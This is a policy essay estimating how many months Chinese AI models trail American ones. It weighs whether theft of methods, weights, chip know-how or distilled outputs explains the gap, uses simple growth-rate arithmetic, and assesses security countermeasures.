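Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put it about six months behind American models. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. In May, CAISI (2026) had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months.

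CAISI treats the models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that a model with ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}},$$

and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so where GPT-5.5 has an even chance, DeepSeek's model has about a 7 per cent chance. CAISI turns such a score into a lag by looking at when American models reached it.

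Estimates of how far V4 Pro lags American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI's estimate looks more reliable, even though CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the outcome. It committed to its list of tests before seeing the scores, and it included tests that aren't public, which makes it much harder for a developer to train on the answers.

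The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In May it found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed models since January, with an average gap of 8 points. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been gaining 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. The two estimates may differ because progress sped up in 2026. The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined, because leading models arrive in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure it: from the American model just above the follower's score, from the one just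 below it, or between two fitted trend lines.

| Published in 2026 | Measured by | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |

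Britain's AI Security Institute measured the lag in cybersecurity capability separately. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, while open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind.

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 seemed to make all these figures obsolete. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models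 completed 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing an exploit, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models managed about 20 times.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main evidence was an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. A five-month gap is only slightly smaller than a six-month one. The committees had a better point about access, since anyone can download Z.ai's model, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

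Gaps in points or percentages look smaller, but they can't be read as time, because the last few points near the top of a test can take many months to gain. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on another index. Stanford's AI Index had found a 2.7 per cent gap in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

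Release dates can also understate the lag. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, points out that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February 2026, while Chinese developers seem to release a model within weeks of finishing it. A thief inside an American company could get the unreleased model, so the lag relevant to espionage is longer than the gap between public releases.

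### Five premises

For espionage to be what keeps Chinese developers this close, all of the following have to be true:

1. The leading developers hold secrets that their rivals lack.
2. Rivals obtain those secrets.
3. Rivals can use them.
4. The secrets relieve whatever is really holding the rivals back.
5. No other channel would have delivered the same thing as soon.

#### Secrets the leaders hold

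In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the unpublished methods of American developers to become worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He thought the developers guarded these methods so badly that China would steal them. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) adds that experiments use most of the computing power at many leading developers. A rival that learned only which experiments had failed could save a lot of computing power.

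Chinese developers also have good methods of their own. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified at the same hearing, describes a technique that DeepSeek invented to reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Z.ai adopted this technique, and Moonshot developed a different one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an industry analyst who says that Chinese algorithms made these calculations about ten times simpler, while American developers at first just used more chips.

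But DeepSeek and Moonshot published these techniques. American developers can use them while keeping their own discoveries secret, so the leaders probably do know things their rivals don't, though outsiders can't tell how much.

#### Whether rivals get them

The best evidence that Chinese developers take anything from American ones concerns distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (word pieces) from American models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called this the "critical core" of the companies' model development. China's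 foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Even if the agencies are right, distillation doesn't reveal the training methods.

There is much less evidence of stolen files. Linwei Ding took thousands of pages from Google, but nobody has linked them to a leading Chinese model. Mahmood told Congress that Ding's thefts began with an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers. The judge later found nothing at trial to indicate that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. Mahmood also cites unnamed insiders who believe that states regularly steal the weights of leading models. They may be right, but their anonymous belief is weak evidence for the most serious claim in the debate.

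#### Whether rivals can use them

The case that espionage speeds the spread of capability is stronger for AI than for chips. East Germany's spies helped most in industries that were already close to the Western level, and Chinese AI developers are only a few months behind. They also have many skilled researchers to draw on. Chan notes that Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reached as much as half in 2022.

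Methods don't always transfer between kinds of hardware, though. Many of Ding's documents dealt with chips that Google designs for itself. A company training on Huawei's processors could borrow the general ideas but would have to rewrite most of the code, and some techniques that help on 100,000 chips may not help on 5,000.

#### Computing power

Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, planned a little over $53 billion across three years. Mahmood largely agrees that China is at a disadvantage. He says it lacks capital, talent and semiconductors, and considers theft a way around these shortages.

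Espionage can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. A stolen method lets a developer do more with the chips it already has, and stolen weights spare it one training run. Neither gives it more chips for running experiments, serving customers or training the next model.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gives the best reply to this objection. In the scenario, Chinese spies copy the weights of a model that triples the speed of its developer's research on algorithms. The stolen model then does the work of the researchers China lacks. But doing that research means running many copies of the model at once, which again takes chips, and China has only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power in the scenario.

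#### Other channels

| Channel | What a follower gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and open models | Methods, sometimes weights | Public |
| Its own research | Methods suited to its own chips | Published papers and models |
| Hiring | Skill and remembered ideas | Public careers |
| Buying or renting chips | Computing power | Trade records and company statements |
| Smuggling chips | Computing power | Indictments and guilty pleas |
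| Distillation | Training examples | Accusations by American developers and agencies |
| Theft of files | Methods, code, possibly weights | Ding's conviction; no known effect on a leading model |

Even China's critics do not attribute its AI progress to theft alone. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) lists large lawful purchases of advanced chips among the ways China acquires AI capability. Chan attributes the short lag to a combination of efficient methods, smuggled chips, foreign data centres, distillation and other factors. He considers the distillation campaigns serious but says they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. The joint House report gives extraction much more weight, concluding that much of the apparent progress depends on it. No one has published a calculation that would settle the question, and Mahmood, who argues for a large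 effect, accepts that the acceleration is hard to estimate.

A secret can lose its value quickly, as happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its method in a paper. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. DeepSeek has denied copying their reasoning. Either way, nobody has shown that DeepSeek needed a stolen file, and OpenAI had already revealed an important part of the secret by showing that the approach worked.

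### What a stolen method would save

Some arithmetic helps to show how large the effect of a theft could be. Effective compute means a developer's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose that it grows $g$-fold a year, and that a stolen method multiplies it by $k$ at once. The thief would otherwise have had to wait $t$ months for the same gain, where $g^{t/12} = k$, so

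$$t = \frac{12 \ln k}{\ln g}.$$

With $k = 3$ and $g = 10$, for illustration, the theft saves 5.7 months.

A current estimate of $g$ combines growth in training compute with progress in methods. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 17 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, from March 2023, so training compute grew 4.3-fold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a halving time of eight months for methods, which adds another factor of 2.8 and makes $g$ about 12. Training compute grew only 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which gives a $g$ of about 4.6. OpenAI seems to have relied less on size for GPT-5. Both values of $g$ use an average for methods that ends in 2023, and progress may well be faster now.

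| Yearly growth, g | Months saved if k = 1.5 | If k = 3 | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 11.1 |

Stealing a method gives a rival only a temporary head start. If the rival would have found the method or read about it a year later anyway, the head start lasts a year.

A complete set of American secrets would be worth between 11 and 22 months at Aschenbrenner's values of $k$, from 10 to 100, when $g$ is 12. He was writing about future methods. But if American developers already held secrets worth that much, and Chinese developers had none of them, Chinese models should trail by at least 11 months even with equal computing power. They trail by about six months with much less computing power. Either the secrets are worth less than he feared, or Chinese developers soon obtain most of them, by theft or by working them out.

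Mahmood argues that only copying explains why Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. The formula suggests another cause. A developer with equally good methods but a quarter of the computing power would always be

$$\frac{12 \ln 4}{\ln 12} \approx 6.7$$

months behind without copying anything. And a lag that has varied between four and 14 months isn't all that regular.

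The actual difference in training compute is often more than fourfold, which supports Mahmood's side. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing power to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, though it rates the GPT-5 figure as speculative. On computing power alone, Kimi should have been about 13 months behind, but it scored close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was only seven months older. That leaves about six months to explain, equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in computing power. Burke, the analyst Osmonbekov quotes, would presumably credit efficient methods, and the House committees would credit extraction. Kimi may also simply do better on benchmarks than in practice. A smaller $g$ would make the unexplained gap larger.

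### What stolen weights would save

Suppose the follower is $L$ months behind and steals the leader's current weights. It gains $L$ months at once, but it would have reached that level by itself in $L$ months, so the gain shrinks by a month every month until it disappears. $L$ is six months by CAISI's July figure and would be four to eight by the other 2026 measurements. A thief who copied a model two months before its release would gain two more months.

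The effect is different if the stolen model also speeds up research. Suppose it lets the follower progress one and a half times as fast, and that the follower's own models can't provide this speedup until they match the stolen one.

| Months since the theft | Gain from the weights alone | Gain if they also speed research by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
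| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 |

For the first four months the two cases are identical, because the follower is still using the stolen model while its own research catches up. After that, its own next model is better than the stolen one. From the sixth month, the follower would have had a comparable research tool without the theft, so the gain stops growing but remains. In general, the lasting gain is $(s-1)L$ months of ordinary progress, where $s$ is the factor by which the model speeds research.

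The *AI 2027* group and people who stress computing power disagree mostly about $s$, the factor by which a stolen model speeds up the follower's overall progress. If the model tripled that pace, the lasting gain would be 12 months, twice the original lag. However, the scenario triples only the pace of research on algorithms, and a model can't make a developer's chips arrive sooner. If the follower had few chips to run copies of the model or test the ideas it produced, $s$ might be barely above one, and the theft would provide little more than an excellent model for half a year. That could still matter a great deal if the model was good at breaking into computers.

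### Chip know-how takes years to have an effect

Stolen chip know-how affects AI models only indirectly. It may help a country's factories make more or better chips, which later give its developers more computing power. According to Chan, China's main near-term bottleneck is its capacity to make advanced chips. Its foundries can't buy EUV machines, so they print fine features by exposing each layer several times on older DUV machines, which lowers yield and raises costs.

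Suppose that better process know-how raised a fab's yield from 40 to 60 per cent. It would get one and a half times as many working chips from the same wafers. If a developer got all its computing power from that fab, this would eventually be worth

$$\frac{12 \ln 1.5}{\ln 12} \approx 2.0$$

months of AI progress. Chinese foundries are aiming for a fivefold increase in advanced chip output within one or two years, which by the same formula would be worth almost eight months. The real effect would be smaller, because Chinese chips made up only 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. And much of any increase would come from new machines and buildings, not from secrets.

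Stolen chipmaking know-how is slow to produce a gain, but the gain lasts longer than one from a stolen training method. CXMT announced its first memory chip about three years after it allegedly received Samsung's recipe, so a similar theft today might not affect AI before 2029 or 2030. But a fab with a good process keeps producing chips after its competitors have learned the same techniques, whereas a training method stops being an advantage once everyone has it. Theft of weights and algorithms is therefore the main concern if AI transforms research within two years, but the loss of a process recipe or lithography know-how could be more serious in a competition lasting ten or twenty years.

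### Whether countermeasures slow the flow

Prosecution is too slow to protect an AI secret. More than four years passed between Ding's first uploads and his sentence, and by then most of the methods in Google's files were probably outdated. A prison sentence of just under a year may still deter other engineers, particularly those with a well-paid career to lose, though no one seems to have measured whether it does. Prosecution also usually punishes the employee and not the company that wanted the files.

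Sanctions can target companies, but so far the United States has used its trade secret sanctions in AI only against Ding's start-up, an investor and that investor's affiliates. The joint House report recommends penalizing illicit extraction, which would mean confronting far larger firms. Sanctions might hurt those firms more, since they want foreign customers. They would also hurt Americans, because businesses across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, according to the committees. And sanctions can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

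Tighter control of accounts may be the best available test of how much distillation matters. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag grew while Chinese developers' chip supply stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they had depended on the outputs of American models. But Washington is tightening chip controls at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

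#### Lost talent

Mahmood warns about insiders and points out that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. Most of them are probably Chinese citizens, and Chinese law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work. But a developer that excluded these researchers to stop a few thieves would lose more than a third of the best people in the field, and it would still miss thieves of other nationalities. Some of the people it turned away would go to Chinese competitors, where they could lawfully use all their skill, so the policy might transfer more know-how than it protected.

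Suspicion can have this effect without any formal exclusion. After the China Initiative, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities for a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and many who consider leaving never do, but the number is large enough to take seriously. Checks on what each employee opens, whatever their nationality, have much less of this effect.

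#### Lost openness

Security also slows a developer's own researchers. Those who can see only their own part of a project repeat one another's failed experiments, and an isolated network makes ordinary work tedious. Suppose strict secrecy slows a leading developer by 5 per cent. The developer then loses 0.6 months of its lead every year. Stealing a secret with $k = 3$ saves a rival about 5.3 months, so the measures are worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of losing such a secret by more than 11 percentage points. That seems easy to achieve for a developer whose files any employee can open. If security is already good, the case for stricter measures is much less clear, unless the model is so dangerous that nobody else should have it for even a month.

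Publishing less has a similar drawback, because it keeps methods from American universities, smaller companies and independent researchers who look for faults in AI models, as well as from Chinese developers. China could share less too. The joint House report says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese developers also stopped publishing their methods, American developers would lose research that they now get for free.
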